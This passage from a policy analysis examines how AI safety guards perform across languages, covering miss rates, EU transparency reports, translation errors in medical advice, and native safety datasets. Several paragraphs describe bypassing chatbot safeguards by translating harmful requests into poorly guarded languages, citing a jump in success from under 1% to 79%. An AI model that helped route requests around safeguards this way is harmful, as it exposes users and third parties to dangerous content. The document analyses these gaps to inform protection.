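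The differences in over-blocking between languages in the table could be due to chance, but the differences in miss rate are much larger than chance would produce. The over-blocking rates of the larger Qwen3Guard differ by 11.2 points between the best- and worst-served languages, and PolyGuard's by 12.3, but chance would produce about 11.6 and 12.6. Their miss rates differ by 68.6 and 39.3 points, against 23.5 and 12.7 expected by chance. A buyer should worry about the differences in miss rate and could ignore those in over-blocking. The differences expected by chance are this large partly because the hateful cases in each language come from only about 20 templates, and a model tends to get cases from the same template all right or all wrong.

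None of the five systems translates messages, so the results are not direct evidence about pivot-based protection. The three guard models are designed to judge requests to a chatbot, so the hate speech test falls outside their purpose. The test cases are also artificial, and some may have been in the training data. But none of the eleven languages is low-resource, so the gaps could well be larger in languages with less data.

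The three researchers also have a commercial interest. Sabadin founded and runs Tuteliq, which develops software for detecting harmful behaviour in online conversations. Harding is a co-founder, and Kingston advises the company. Their paper argues that safeguards should judge what a message does instead of which words it contains. Tuteliq takes the same approach, which is a reason for caution about that argument. The commercial interest matters less for the statistics, which anyone can check with the formula above, and the researchers did not test a Tuteliq product.

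### What the European Union requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act already requires platforms with at least 45 million users in the EU to report how accurate their automated moderation is in each official language of the member states, and how many moderators they have for each language. The rules cover content that people post on platforms, and guarding a chatbot is a different task, but they are the largest trial so far of publishing reliability by language.

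At first, platforms chose their own measures. Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025), which covers January to June 2025, uses the share of automatically removed posts that the company later restored. This share ranges from 5.9% in Slovenian to 24.7% in Maltese. The report's overall figure for Facebook and Instagram together is 4.1%, lower than Facebook's figure for any of the 24 languages, presumably because it covers more than posts. Anyone who saw only the overall figure would have overestimated the system's accuracy for posts in all 24 languages.

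The measure leaves out harmful posts that Facebook never removed, and it tracks even wrongful removals poorly. Meta notes that it does not restore every post removed by mistake, and that not every restored post had been removed by mistake. For Irish the rate was 6.3%, but Meta listed no reviewers for Irish on either platform. The rate may be low because few people complained or because nobody could judge their complaints. Meta had one reviewer for Maltese and three each for Estonian and Latvian, compared with 635 for German.

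The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) has since replaced these home-made measures with a standard template that requires three figures for each language. Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are correct, precision is the share of flagged items that break the rules, and recall is the share of rule-breaking items that the system catches. The miss rate is one minus recall. Moderators count towards a language if they have at least level B2 (upper intermediate) proficiency in it, which may not be enough to recognize local slang and veiled threats.

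The template falls short of the protocol in several ways. It has no column for the number of test cases or for an interval, and it lists the over-blocking rate only as an example of what a platform may add. Platforms usually count a post that mixes languages under the predominant one, so blends like Hinglish would get no figures of their own. The reporting duty also covers only the official languages, so a platform need not report on Arabic, Kurdish or Pashto, although many people in the EU speak them and their speakers may be the worst protected.

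The first reports to use the template covered July to December 2025 and were due by the end of February 2026. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examines the reports from the eight largest social media platforms. The table gives the overall figures the platforms reported, with the miss rate calculated from recall.

| Platform | Breakdown | Accuracy | Precision | Miss rate |
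|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 24 languages | 100% | 96% | 48% |
| Instagram | 24 languages | 100% | 97% | 27% |
| LinkedIn | 22 languages | 99% | 98% | 13% |
| X | 7 languages | 99% | 100% | 1% |
| Snapchat | By country | 84% | 94% | 5% |
| TikTok | By country | 92% | 98% | 6% |
| YouTube, user content | By country | 99% | 86% | over 99% |
| Pinterest | None | 92% | 96% | 7% |

At most four of the eight platforms reported by language, as the law requires. The count may be three, because Trujillo and colleagues include LinkedIn among the four but elsewhere describe its figures as broken down by country. Country figures are a poor substitute for language figures, since those for Belgium combine French and Dutch, and those for Germany would not reveal a failure in Arabic.

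Facebook's figures show that a system can be highly accurate and still miss much of the harmful content. Suppose 100 of a million posts break the rules, and the system catches 52 of them and wrongly flags two others. Its 50 mistakes in a million decisions give it an accuracy of 99.995%, but it misses 48% of the harmful posts. A system that never flagged anything would still be 99.99% accurate, because most posts are harmless.

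The figures are hard to compare across platforms. YouTube reported that it missed over 99% of rule-breaking user content but less than 0.1% of rule-breaking advertisements. The gap probably comes from different ways of counting, since the template lets each platform choose its method. Other numbers in the reports are also doubtful. Trujillo and colleagues compared them with a public database in which platforms must record each moderation decision. YouTube reported about 30 million actions taken on its own initiative against user content for breaking its terms, while the database contains 170,000. Facebook's two counts differed by about 7%.

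Zornetta (2026) notes that critics have long seen transparency reports as public relations, and argues that disclosures are meaningful only if outsiders can verify them. For this reason, the Digital Services Act also requires independent audits. Trujillo and colleagues recommend clearer definitions and automatically checking each report before publication. Platforms completed a second round of reports in August 2026, according to Checkstep, which sells moderation software.

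Snapchat explained that it generally does not track the language of content. A company with a pivot-based safeguard could not use this excuse, because its system identifies the language of each message in order to translate it. But it should not rely on those labels for its reliability figures. If the detector mislabels romanized Hindi as English, the resulting misses will count against English, and Hindi's figures will look better than they should. The company needs test messages whose language a speaker has confirmed.

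### Readers, abusers and responsibility

Supporters can argue that the figures are useful to people who act on users' behalf, even though most users will never open a spreadsheet of recall rates and someone who speaks only Lao could not read one in English. The European Commission, in *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026), expects researchers, journalists and citizens to use the standardized reports. An independent dashboard by Maynard already combines the reports of 33 services, including their accuracy figures by language. However, it leaves out the platforms' explanatory notes and treats empty cells as zero or not applicable, so a careless reader might mistake a missing figure for a result.

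This reply is stronger for organizations that choose a chatbot for others, such as the clinic with the nurse, than for people who use one on their own. A short warning in the user's language, shown when someone asks about medicines or self-harm, would reach more of these people than a table. But learning that the safeguard misses 39% of harmful messages may not change what someone without a doctor does, so the warning would help only if it pointed to something better, such as a help line that answers in that language.

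A more serious worry is that someone who wants instructions for a weapon could look up the language with the highest miss rate in a published table and translate the request into it. However, abusers can find languages where safeguards are weak without the table, by using a free translator and trying several. The general weakness has also been public for years. Sabadin and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Yong, Menghini and Bach in which translation into low-resource languages raised the success rate of harmful requests to a chatbot from under 1% to 79%. Ordinary users and small organizations are much less likely to run such tests, so withholding the table mainly keeps the information from them.

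The reply is less convincing for detailed figures. A table of miss rates for each type of weapon in each language would save an abuser work but be of little use to a clinic. The developer could publish overall rates for each language and give the details to regulators in confidence. EU rules on risk assessments and audits offer a model. The European Commission explains that, in exceptional cases, platforms may remove passages from the public versions if publishing them would create serious security weaknesses or harm users. They must justify each removal to the Commission and the national regulator. Confidential reporting alone would not be enough, because buyers could not compare products and speakers could not check whether the figures match their experience.

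Disclosure may also shift responsibility to the user. Once a developer has published a 39% miss rate for a language, it can say that speakers of that language knew the risk and used the product anyway. This defence holds only if they read the warning, understood it and had a reasonable alternative, which is least likely for the people with the weakest protection. It also doesn't cover third parties who never accepted the terms of use, such as someone whose dog a neighbour poisons with a chatbot's help.

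Publication can also work against the developer, because it proves that the company knew about the gap. A court or regulator can then ask what the company did about it. A developer could make this scrutiny more likely by publishing a commitment with the figures, such as sending doubtful cases in poorly served languages to human reviewers who speak them, as Sabadin and colleagues advise. They also warn platforms not to assume that nothing harmful happened just because a system flagged nothing in a language it barely supports.

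A published gap can also create a bad incentive, because the quickest way to shrink it is to drop the worst-served language. Without romanized Hindi, PolyGuard's gap in missed hate falls from 39.3 to 15.1 points, but no speaker is better protected. Regulators who judge developers by the gap would therefore also have to ask which languages developers have dropped, and whether speakers of those languages are better off without the product.

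## The case for restricting features or withholding a language

A developer that knows its safeguard is weak in a language can restrict features or withhold the language before release. Supporters want a rule that no feature is available in a language until its safeguard has passed a stated test in that language. If the safeguard fails only on medical questions, the developer would switch off medical advice in that language and offer the rest. If it fails on everything, the developer would withhold the language.

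Which languages would be restricted depends on the pass mark. In the hate speech test by Sabadin and colleagues, a limit of 15% on the miss rate would bar the larger Qwen3Guard from five of the eleven languages: romanized Hindi, Arabic, Mandarin, Polish and German. A limit of 25% would bar it only from romanized Hindi and Arabic. A limit of 15% on the over-blocking rate would bar it from all eleven, including English. A developer that applied the rule consistently might have to switch off features in English too. If it exempted English, it would hold other languages to a standard that English doesn't meet.

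The size of the test also matters. Suppose the developer must show that the miss rate is below 15% even at the upper end of the 95% interval. By the intervals given earlier, a safeguard with 10 misses in 100 cases would fail, and one with 80 in 800 would pass. The rule therefore keeps features from speakers of languages with little test data, even if the safeguard works for them. Supporters can reply that the burden of proof belongs with the developer, but speakers have to wait for the features until the developer meets it.

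### Errors that appear after the English check

Medical advice is the obvious feature to restrict. Some pivot-based systems write the answer in English and then translate it into the user's language, so a guard that checks the English answer can't catch errors in that translation.

Nigatu, Mehandru and colleagues (2025), in *Viability of Machine Translation for Healthcare in Low-Resourced Languages*, tested how serious such mistakes can be. They used Google Translate to put 500 English sentences into Amharic and 500 into Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. Half the sentences came from general health information and half from a Boston hospital's discharge summaries. Native speakers rated each translation for meaning and clinical risk, and a physician who speaks both languages checked the ratings.

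In Tigrinya, Google Translate consistently turned "antibiotic" into "insecticide". One patient's instructions stated that the hospital had given insecticide intravenously and was sending the patient home with more to take by mouth. "Smallpox" became "syphilis", and "fever" became "coughing". "Strict non-weight bearing" lost its negation, which reversed the instruction, and an Amharic prescription gave the dose of amoxicillin without naming the drug. The English originals were correct and harmless, so they should not have triggered an English guard.

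Nigatu and colleagues also tried to improve the translations without changing the translator, either by having a language model rephrase the English sentence first or by translating through Arabic, which is related to both languages. Both methods reduced the number of life-threatening errors, but neither removed them all, and "antibiotic" still became "insecticide". Rephrasing also added errors. In one case "stump" became "remaining part of your hand", although the original did not specify which limb the patient had lost.

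The results support restricting some medical uses more than others. Across both languages, 46.6% of sentences from discharge summaries lost their meaning in translation, compared with 38.5% from general health information. The most dangerous errors were also much more common in the discharge summaries. A developer could therefore keep general information, such as a page about malaria, and switch off instructions to individual patients, though 38.5% is a high error rate for general information too.

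Nigatu and colleagues chose sentences to show varied errors, including many with several medical terms, so these percentages are not everyday error rates. They also translated from English, so the results don't show how often a guard would misread a Tigrinya speaker's question.

### What the asylum test adds

Legal advice is another candidate for restriction. Mozilla.ai's *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails* tested three guards on three chatbots' answers to 30 questions about asylum, each asked in English and Farsi. The guards scored the answers against a policy on safe and accurate advice, applying it once in each language. An annotator fluent in both languages scored the same answers for comparison.

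Changing only the language of the policy shifted Glider's score by two or more points in 36% to 53% of cases. FlowJudge's score shifted that much in at most 3.3% of cases. The third guard, based on OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, only accepts or rejects answers, and it changed its verdict in 10% to 21% of cases. Glider scored each answer only once with each version of the policy, so some of its shifts may be random variation. The GPT-5-nano figures are averages of three runs.

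FlowJudge was consistent partly because it gave almost everything lenient scores. The table shows its average scores next to the annotator's, on a scale from 1 (harmful) to 5 (safe).

| Chatbot | Annotator: English answers | Annotator: Farsi answers | FlowJudge: English answers | FlowJudge: Farsi answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.53 | 4.31 | 4.90 | 4.70 |
| GPT-4o | 3.93 | 3.66 | 4.36 | 4.60 |
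| Mistral Small | 4.10 | 3.55 | 4.53 | 4.74 |

The annotator found all three chatbots worse in Farsi, but FlowJudge rated two of them better in Farsi. A developer who relied on FlowJudge to decide where legal advice was safe would have trusted those two more in Farsi, where they were weaker.

The guards also judged facts they could not check. When asked how long a rejected asylum applicant in Milan has to appeal, the chatbots gave periods of around 15 and 30 days, and their English and Farsi answers did not always agree. FlowJudge still described answers as factual and fully compliant. Other dangers are specific to asylum, such as advice to contact one's embassy, which is harmless for a tourist but can expose a political refugee to persecution. Passing a general test for toxic language therefore does not show that a safeguard can protect asylum seekers.

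The study gives the developer more reason to restrict asylum advice in both English and Farsi than in Farsi alone. With the English policy, the GPT-5-nano guard rejected 11 of Mistral Small's 30 English answers, and the annotator would have rejected none of them. The study is small, with one annotator and one language besides English.

### Switching a feature off

Some features are easy to switch off because they are separate parts of the product. A developer can remove a companion character for minors from the Lao version of an app, or disable tool use, which lets a chatbot send messages, make payments or run programs. Neither restriction requires the system to understand a message.

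Medical and legal advice are harder to restrict because people ask for them in the same text box as everything else. A pivot-based system has to recognize the topic from the English translation, so if the translator garbles the symptoms, the restriction fails along with the safeguard it was meant to replace. The developer could avoid this by switching off free-form conversation in the language and offering a menu of prepared answers, but that comes close to withholding the chatbot.

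The system also has to identify when someone is using the restricted language. Going by the user's country would restrict English speakers in Nigeria and miss Igbo speakers in London. The language of the app's menus is little better, because many people leave it in English. Detecting the language of each message is more precise, but if the restricted language is rare, many of the restricted messages may be in other languages. Suppose 100 of 10,000 messages are in the restricted language. A detector that correctly identifies 90 of them and mislabels 1% of the other 9,900 would restrict 189 messages, 99 of them by mistake.

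Mixed-language messages, which *Bridging the Multilingual Safety Divide* (2026) describes as part of everyday use in the Global South, have no single correct language label. If the developer applies the rule for the language with the least reliable safeguards, bilingual people lose features whenever they use a word from that language. If it applies the rule for the message's main language, users can get around the restriction by adding English words.

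Users can also switch to English. This works well for someone who writes English well, because the English safeguard is stronger. Someone with little English may describe symptoms wrongly or misunderstand the answer, and the safeguard's English test results are weak evidence of how it handles such messages, because the tests use fluent text. A user may also write in English and ask for a reply in Tigrinya, so the developer has to restrict the language of answers as well as questions to keep the insecticide error from returning.

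Instead of switching a feature off, the developer can add human reviewers. In the earlier example using X-Guard's error rates outside English, the guard stops about 2,345 of 10,000 messages and lets 35 harmful ones through. A reviewer who needs two minutes per message can check 240 in an eight-hour day, so ten reviewers could check everything the guard stopped in a day. They would release the harmless messages but never see the 35 harmful ones that passed. To catch those too, reviewers would have to check all 10,000 messages, which would take about 42 people. That may be possible for a small maternal health service, but hardly for a general chatbot in a language for which the company employs one speaker.

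### Limits already in use

Developers already restrict some models by language, at least on paper. Meta's model card for Llama 3.1 (2024) lists eight supported languages and treats use in any other as out of scope unless the developer building on the model takes responsibility for making it safe in that language. Meta's card for NLLB-200, the translation model from *No Language Left Behind*, restricts uses instead, describing the model as a research release not meant for production or for medical or legal texts. Nothing in either model enforces these limits, so they mostly determine who is responsible if something goes wrong.

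Facebook went further in 2018 and removed Burmese translation from its site while it worked on the quality. Reuters had reported, in *Why Facebook is losing the war on hate speech in Myanmar* (2018), that the site's translation tool turned a Burmese call to kill Muslims into an English sentence about a rainbow.

The clearest legal limit applies to health care in the United States. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act forbids discrimination in health programs that receive federal money. Its regulations, in eCFR's *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency*, require a qualified human translator to review a machine translation when the text is critical to a person's rights, benefits or access to care, when accuracy is essential, or when the source contains complex, non-literal or technical language. Discharge instructions would meet all three conditions.

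According to Slator's *US Health Agency Set to Mandate Machine Translation Post-Editing for ‘Critical Text’*, the Department of Health and Human Services justified the requirement with its research review, which found error rates too high for health settings in every study. The department published the final rule in May 2024, so its review predates current models. The results for Amharic and Tigrinya suggest the concern was still justified for these languages a year later.

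The requirement remains in force. In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down parts of the rule, but only as far as they extended sex discrimination to gender identity. The other provisions still apply, as the department's notice in the Federal Register (2026) confirms. In July 2026 the department also ended disparate-impact liability, which covers practices that have a discriminatory effect without a discriminatory purpose, under its regulations for Title VI of the Civil Rights Act (HHS, 2026). LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* (2026) reports that the change took effect immediately. It doesn't affect the wording on translation, which is in a different set of regulations. But few developers intend their safeguards to be weak in Tigrinya, so patients who complain about the effect will probably find Title VI less useful than before.

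Unlike the rule that supporters of restriction want, the translation requirement depends on what a text is for, and it applies equally to Spanish and Tigrinya, however well the machine translates them. Regulators therefore don't have to test each language, but the rule requires review even where the machine is reliable. It also suits live conversation poorly, since a patient who asks a chatbot about chest pain at night can't wait for a translator. In an emergency, the regulations let an unqualified adult interpret until a qualified interpreter is available, but they make no such exception for machine translation.

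It is also unclear whether the requirement covers a translation used only by the guard. A hospital chatbot that translates a patient's message for a safety check is using machine translation on a text where accuracy is essential. But the patient never sees the translation, and a hospital might argue that the regulations concern only communication between people.

### Myanmar and Ethiopia

The most serious evidence for withholding a whole language comes from social media. Facebook grew rapidly in Myanmar with very few staff who could read Burmese. Military officers and nationalists used it to spread hatred of the Rohingya, a Muslim minority, and in 2017 the security forces killed thousands of Rohingya and drove hundreds of thousands out of the country. Amnesty International says that Facebook's algorithms were "intensifying a storm of hatred" in the months and years before this violence. The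 blog post *AI companies are at risk of making Silicon Valley's harmful mistakes* quotes this passage and warns that AI companies could repeat the pattern.

In *Human Rights Impact Assessment: Facebook in Myanmar* (2018), which Facebook commissioned, the corporate responsibility consultancy BSR concluded that the company had not done enough to stop people from using its platform to incite violence. BSR recommended that Facebook enforce its hate speech rules more strictly, form a team that understood the country, adopt a company-wide human rights policy, publish enforcement figures for Myanmar, and preserve evidence of abuses.

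Amnesty reached a similar conclusion about the war in northern Ethiopia in *A Death Sentence for My Father* (2023). The father in the title is Meareg Amare, a Tigrayan chemistry professor. In 2021, Facebook users posted his name and picture with false accusations against him. His son reported the posts, but gunmen killed the professor within weeks. Amnesty demanded compensation for the victims, changes to the algorithms that spread such posts, and proper moderation in Ethiopian languages.

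Neither organization asked Facebook to stop serving a language. By 2018 Facebook was the main way to get news online in Myanmar, and withdrawing it would have cut off many innocent people, including those documenting the violence. The two cases therefore support testing before launch much more than withdrawing years later. They also support restricting particular features. Amnesty's main complaint was that Facebook promoted hateful posts, and the company could have offered messaging in Burmese without a feed that ranks posts by how much reaction they provoke.

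Supporters of withholding can also point out that most of the victims in these cases had not chosen the risk. A Rohingya villager without a phone could die because of what other people read on theirs, so the argument that users accept the danger in return for the benefits doesn't apply to such victims. Unlike Facebook, chatbots usually answer one person at a time and don't show the answer to a million others. The comparison is therefore closest for features that produce or distribute messages in bulk, and weakest for private questions, such as one about homework.

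### Is withholding a form of levelling down?

The main philosophical objection to withholding comes from a debate about the value of equality. In his 1991 lecture *Equality or Priority?*, the philosopher Derek Parfit considered the view that inequality is bad in itself. If it is, then removing it is good in at least one respect, even when the better-off lose something and nobody gains. On this view, if sighted people lost their eyes, that would be an improvement in one way, because it would make them equal to the blind. Parfit called this the levelling down objection, and many philosophers regard it as a strong reason to reject the view.

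Larry Temkin, who has defended equality against Parfit, accepts that blinding the sighted would be better in one respect but denies that this is absurd. He argues that an outcome can be worse even if it is worse for nobody. For example, it seems bad if the wicked fare better than saints, even if no saint would gain from a change. Temkin still does not think anyone should be blinded, because equality is only one of the things that matter, and the loss of sight outweighs it.

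Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) show in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* that the problem occurs in software. Researchers often define fairness as a small gap in performance between groups. If a cancer-screening system finds fewer tumours in one group of patients, a developer can close the gap by making it miss more tumours in the other group. The three researchers want developers to set minimum standards that the system must meet for every group, so that developers comply by improving results for any group below the standard.

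The same distinction applies to the test a language must pass to be allowed. Suppose the rule allows a language only if its miss rate is within 10 points of the English rate. If the miss rate is 7% in English and 39% in the other language, a developer could pass by weakening the English safeguard until it missed 29%, which would be levelling down in Parfit's sense. If the rule instead requires a miss rate below 15% in every language, weakening the English safeguard doesn't help the developer pass. Supporters of restriction need a fixed limit of this kind, and they can defend it without believing that equality is valuable in itself.

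Withholding a language also does not make people more equal in any ordinary sense. English speakers keep the chatbot and Tigrinya speakers get nothing, so the gap in access grows. Critics would do better to drop the comparison with Parfit's example and object that the developer takes a benefit away from people who already have less.

Supporters reply that declining to impose a risk is not levelling down. A company that doesn't sell a car with weak brakes takes nothing from its customers, and it is trying to avoid injuring people, including pedestrians who would never have bought the car, rather than to promote equality. If withholding the chatbot prevents even one serious injury, it has helped somebody, so it doesn't fit the definition of levelling down.

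This reply works best before launch and for harm to third parties. Switching off a chatbot that people have relied on for two years takes something from them. The word "impose" also fits badly when an adult knows the risk and would rather have a flawed adviser than none. The reply also holds only if withholding reduces harm, which depends on where people go instead.

### Where the users go

In the invented example, the guard misses 39% of risky conversations in one language, so if the developer offers the service in that language, 390 of every 1,000 get past the guard. If the developer withholds the service, any of those 1,000 conversations that move to a tool without safeguards go unchecked. Withholding therefore reduces the number of misses only if fewer than 39% of the conversations move. If 20% move, withholding prevents 190 misses, but if 60% move, it adds 210.

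If the other tool has its own safeguard with miss rate *u*, the limit becomes 0.39/*u*. The table gives the limit for both languages in the example.

| Miss rate of the other tool | Limit where the withheld guard misses 39% | Limit where the withheld guard misses 7% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (no safeguard) | 39% | 7% |
| 80% | 49% | 9% |
| 60% | 65% | 12% |
| 39% | 100% | 18% |

Withholding is therefore much easier to defend where the guard is weak. If the guard misses only 7%, withholding the language backfires once even a small minority of users moves to a less protected tool. The result also changes if some users switch to the English version of the same product. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 conversations move to an unprotected tool, 400 move to English, where the guard misses 7%, and 300 never take place. The total is 328 misses, fewer than 390, even though 700 of the conversations still happen.

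Nobody can calculate in advance what share of users will move elsewhere, and it will differ between features. Someone who wants instructions for a poison will probably look elsewhere, but a teenager who would have drifted into a conversation about self-harm with a companion character might not. A count of misses also weights every miss equally, although the people who move may be the most determined and dangerous. It also leaves out the chatbot's trained refusals, which may stop some of what the guard misses.

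The largest omission in the case for withholding a language is the benefit people lose, such as help with schoolwork or farming. Suppose the 1,000 risky conversations are among 100,000 in total, and 20% of all conversations move elsewhere. Withholding the language prevents 190 misses but ends 79,200 harmless conversations. At X-Guard's over-blocking rate of 23%, the guard would have blocked some of these anyway, leaving about 61,000, or roughly 320 for each miss prevented. Whether this is worth it depends on what those conversations contained.

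The same arithmetic favours restricting a feature over withholding the language. Suppose all 1,000 risky conversations are among 10,000 about medicine, and the developer switches off only medical advice. If 20% again move elsewhere, this still prevents 190 misses but loses only about 5,500 useful conversations, or 29 for each miss prevented. But those 29 are medical conversations, which may be worth far more to someone without a doctor than 320 about other things.

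The count also covers only a single period, while the effects of withholding a language can last longer. A developer that doesn't offer a service in a language earns no revenue from it to pay for a better safeguard and receives no messages in it from which to build one. Unless the developer commits to a date and a budget for the next test, a temporary restriction can easily become permanent.

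## The case for native data and native safeguards

Supporters of native safeguards want developers to build a new safeguard from examples, labels and categories of harm that speakers produce in their own language. Deploying the system, publishing the gap or withholding the language would each leave the existing weak safeguard unchanged. Supporters argue that a better translator would not be enough, because a system that translates messages into English before classifying them also judges them by English speakers' ideas of harm. *AfriHate* (Muhammad, Abdulmumin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of *aboki*, which means "friend" in northern Nigeria but can be an insult in the south. A translator has to choose one meaning, and the English classifier receives only that one.

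On this view, developers need native tests to measure the gap, native training data to close it, and native categories to detect harms that English lists leave out. A developer could accept one of these claims and reject another, for example by training on translations but testing on messages that native speakers wrote.

### Tests and categories

Translated tests contain many errors. In *LinguaSafe*, Ning, Gu and colleagues (2025) examined a sample of 500 items from the Bengali and Malay parts of their safety test. When a language model translated the English prompts, 71% of the Bengali and 36% of the Malay translations contained errors. Having a model assess and revise the translations cut these rates to 12% and 3%. Some of the errors were probably too small to affect whether a prompt was harmful, but a developer needs someone who speaks the language to check. *LinguaSafe* also cites earlier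 research in which text that people wrote in their own language was more toxic than text translated from English and expressed harm in subtler ways, so a translated test may be too easy.

Even a perfect translation doesn't help if the safeguard has no category for the harm. A classifier trained without examples of caste abuse, for instance, may not flag it even when it is translated faithfully. *IndicSafe* (2026) presents 6,000 test prompts on caste, religion, gender and misinformation in South Asia, subjects that English safety tests often omit. However, the prompts were written in English before native speakers translated them into 12 languages, so their wording is not local.

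The Albanian test *AlbanianLLMSafety* (Zaghouani, Aldous and Fejzullaj, 2026) has the opposite mixture. Its 2,951 short prompts were written directly in Albanian, a language with about 7.5 million speakers, but its 11 categories, such as self-harm, violence and radicalization, came from the general research literature. The prompts are in Standard Albanian, although the researchers warn that harmful slang often appears in dialects and informal speech. All 11 categories describe harms, so the set can reveal missed harm but not over-blocking. The researchers have not yet published results for any chatbot.

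### What native training data achieved

AfriHate tests whether native training data improves hate speech detection. It contains about 90,000 tweets in 15 African languages, from 1,250 in one Arabic dialect to 21,092 in Swahili. Native speakers labelled each tweet hateful, abusive or neutral. Twitter's search tools supported only two of the languages, so the researchers searched by keywords, user names and locations. They also asked social media influencers to collect insults from their followers to use as additional keywords.

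The researchers then trained a small language model on the labelled tweets and compared it with GPT-4o, OpenAI's general model from 2024. They scored both with F1, which combines precision and recall into a number from 0 to 100. The small model averaged 78. GPT-4o averaged about 62 without examples and about 71 with 20 labelled examples in its instructions. Native data therefore helped both models, and GPT-4o gained about 9 points from only 20 examples. A current general model might do better than GPT-4o, so the small model's lead may not last.

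The gain also varied by language. In one run, the small model scored only 12 at recognizing hateful tweets in Yorùbá, while GPT-4o scored 53. Muhammad and colleagues point to a shortage of training examples, with only 150 hateful tweets in the Yorùbá data. That can't be the whole explanation, because the small model scored 80 in Zulu, where the data contain 147. A developer could pay for native data and still get a poor safeguard, so it also has to test the safeguard itself.

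Speakers also disagree about what counts as hate. On a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 complete agreement, the annotators reached 0.81 in Zulu and Kinyarwanda but only 0.46 in Somali and Tigrinya. Partly because wrongful flags are so likely, Muhammad and colleagues say nobody should use models built on their data to remove posts automatically. They want native or near-native speakers to review the decisions. Their classifiers also label tweets, not requests to a chatbot.

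### How much of the data is native

Projects that call for native data often rely partly on translation. According to *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), native authors must write a safety test for Southeast Asia, because a machine-translated English test would miss local harms and norms. But for part of the benchmark, Google's system translated English prompts and bilingual annotators corrected the translations.

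LinguaSafe's 45,000 entries combine native text, translations, and translations adapted to local names, laws and customs. It covers 12 languages, of which Ning and colleagues class only Malay and Bengali as low-resource. They took much of the native text from online forums and social media, then used two existing guard models to pick out the harmful material. If those models miss a kind of abuse in Serbian, LinguaSafe is likely to miss it too. Native speakers also helped find examples, which may have filled some of these gaps.

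Text from the web may not be native. An opinion piece in Global Voices (2026) describes well-meaning people who publish machine-translated pages in languages they can't check, and AI developers who then train models on the mistakes.

Shan, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *SEALGuard*, used no native data and still reported excellent results. They used Google Translate to translate 29,604 English prompts into nine other languages, including Lao, Khmer and Burmese. They trained their guard on 5% of the prompts and tested it on 90%. Their guard caught 97% of the harmful prompts, and 99% of the prompts it flagged were harmful. Meta's Llama Guard 3 caught 49% of the harmful prompts.

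These figures are little evidence of how well the guard handles messages that people write themselves. The same translator was used for the training and test prompts, so the guard was tested on the style of translation it had been trained on. The harmless prompts also all came from one collection and the harmful ones from others, so the guard could have done well partly by recognizing differences in style between the collections.

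The table shows what speakers contributed to each dataset.

| Dataset | Languages | Size | Written or labelled by speakers | Translated or made by machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AfriHate | 15 | About 90,000 tweets | Tweets and labels | None |
| AlbanianLLMSafety | 1 | 2,951 prompts | Prompts | English versions for reference |
| LinguaSafe | 12 | 45,000 entries | Native entries, corrections | Translated entries, first severity ratings |
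| IndicSafe | 12 | 6,000 prompts | Translations from English | None |
| SEALGuard's data | 10, with English | 296,040 prompts | None outside English | All prompts outside English |

### Training on 13 languages to cover 100

Bansal and Mishra trained their guard, *CREST*, on 13 languages, which is cheaper than collecting data in every language. The guard is based on XLM-R, an open model that turns a sentence in any of 100 languages into a list of numbers. Sentences in related languages, or in languages that share a script, tend to get similar lists. To choose the 13 languages, Bansal and Mishra translated the same prompts into all 100, averaged the lists for each language, and sorted the languages into eight groups with similar averages. They picked training languages from across the groups, expecting that training in Hindi, for instance, would also improve detection in Sindhi.

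On six translated safety tests, the larger version of the guard had an average F1 score of 86.3 in English and 84.8 across 11 languages it had not been trained on, with scores ranging from 82.6 in Icelandic to 86.3 in Javanese. For Assamese and Sindhi, the researchers compared training in the language itself with training only in Hindi. Training in the language itself raised the score by less than a point in Assamese and lowered it slightly in Sindhi. But the Assamese and Sindhi training examples were also translations, so the comparison does not show how much native data would add.

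The grouping may matter less than the method suggests. A guard trained on Hindi scored 86.3 across six Indian languages, while one trained on Chinese scored 82.7. Across six East and Southeast Asian languages, the Chinese-trained guard scored less than a point higher than the Hindi-trained one. Training on both gave the best average in both regions.

Results were much worse on Cultural Kaleidoscope, a test with local content that its developers collected without translating an existing test. The larger version scored 56.8 and the smaller one 69.4. The larger version had been better on the translated tests, both in English and in all 11 untrained languages, so a developer who relied on those tests would have chosen the wrong model. An English-only guard scored 67.4 on Cultural Kaleidoscope, which suggests that the test is in English. If so, the low scores reflect unfamiliar local norms rather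 than poor translation, and they support the case for native categories and tests.

Another result favours the pivot. Bansal and Mishra used IndicSafe, probably an earlier version of the dataset described above. Their larger guard scored 81.8 on the Indian-language prompts and 84.9 on an English version, on which a PolyGuard model scored 91.4. With translations that good, a developer would do better with a strong English guard. But if these prompts also began in English, they are easier to translate back into English than a message originally written in Tamil.

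*SEA-Guard* (2026) reduces the work by using synthetic training data for Southeast Asia and having native speakers only check samples. Thirty-two people who grew up in the region each reviewed 100 examples. They judged 79.5% to be high quality, 12.3% to be correctly labelled but less well written, and the remaining 8.2% to be poorly written and wrongly labelled. This saves speakers' time, but someone who checks a finished example is less likely to think of a harm that is missing from the whole set.

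### Cost, exposure and delay

Africa alone has more than 2,000 languages, so no developer will soon build a separate safeguard for each. Schlaepfer (2026), in *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Should Tackle the AI Language Gap*, writes that just demanding more investment in thousands of languages is "hardly practical". He suggests that governments pool needs and resources across borders and start where investment would help the most people. That would favour large languages and could leave speakers of small ones waiting indefinitely. A developer could limit the problem by training on a few languages from each language group and paying for tests written natively in every language it offers.

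Published costs are scarce. Muhammad and colleagues report only that their annotators earned more than the minimum wage. As a rough estimate, if each test case takes 15 minutes of speakers' time at $15 an hour, it costs $3.75. By the earlier estimate, a test needs 200 harmful and 200 harmless cases for each type of harm. Covering the 11 categories of the Albanian set would therefore take 4,400 cases and cost $16,500 per language, or about $2.2 million for the 132 languages X-Guard covers. Recruitment, training data and later updates would add to this, but a large AI company could afford the test many times over.

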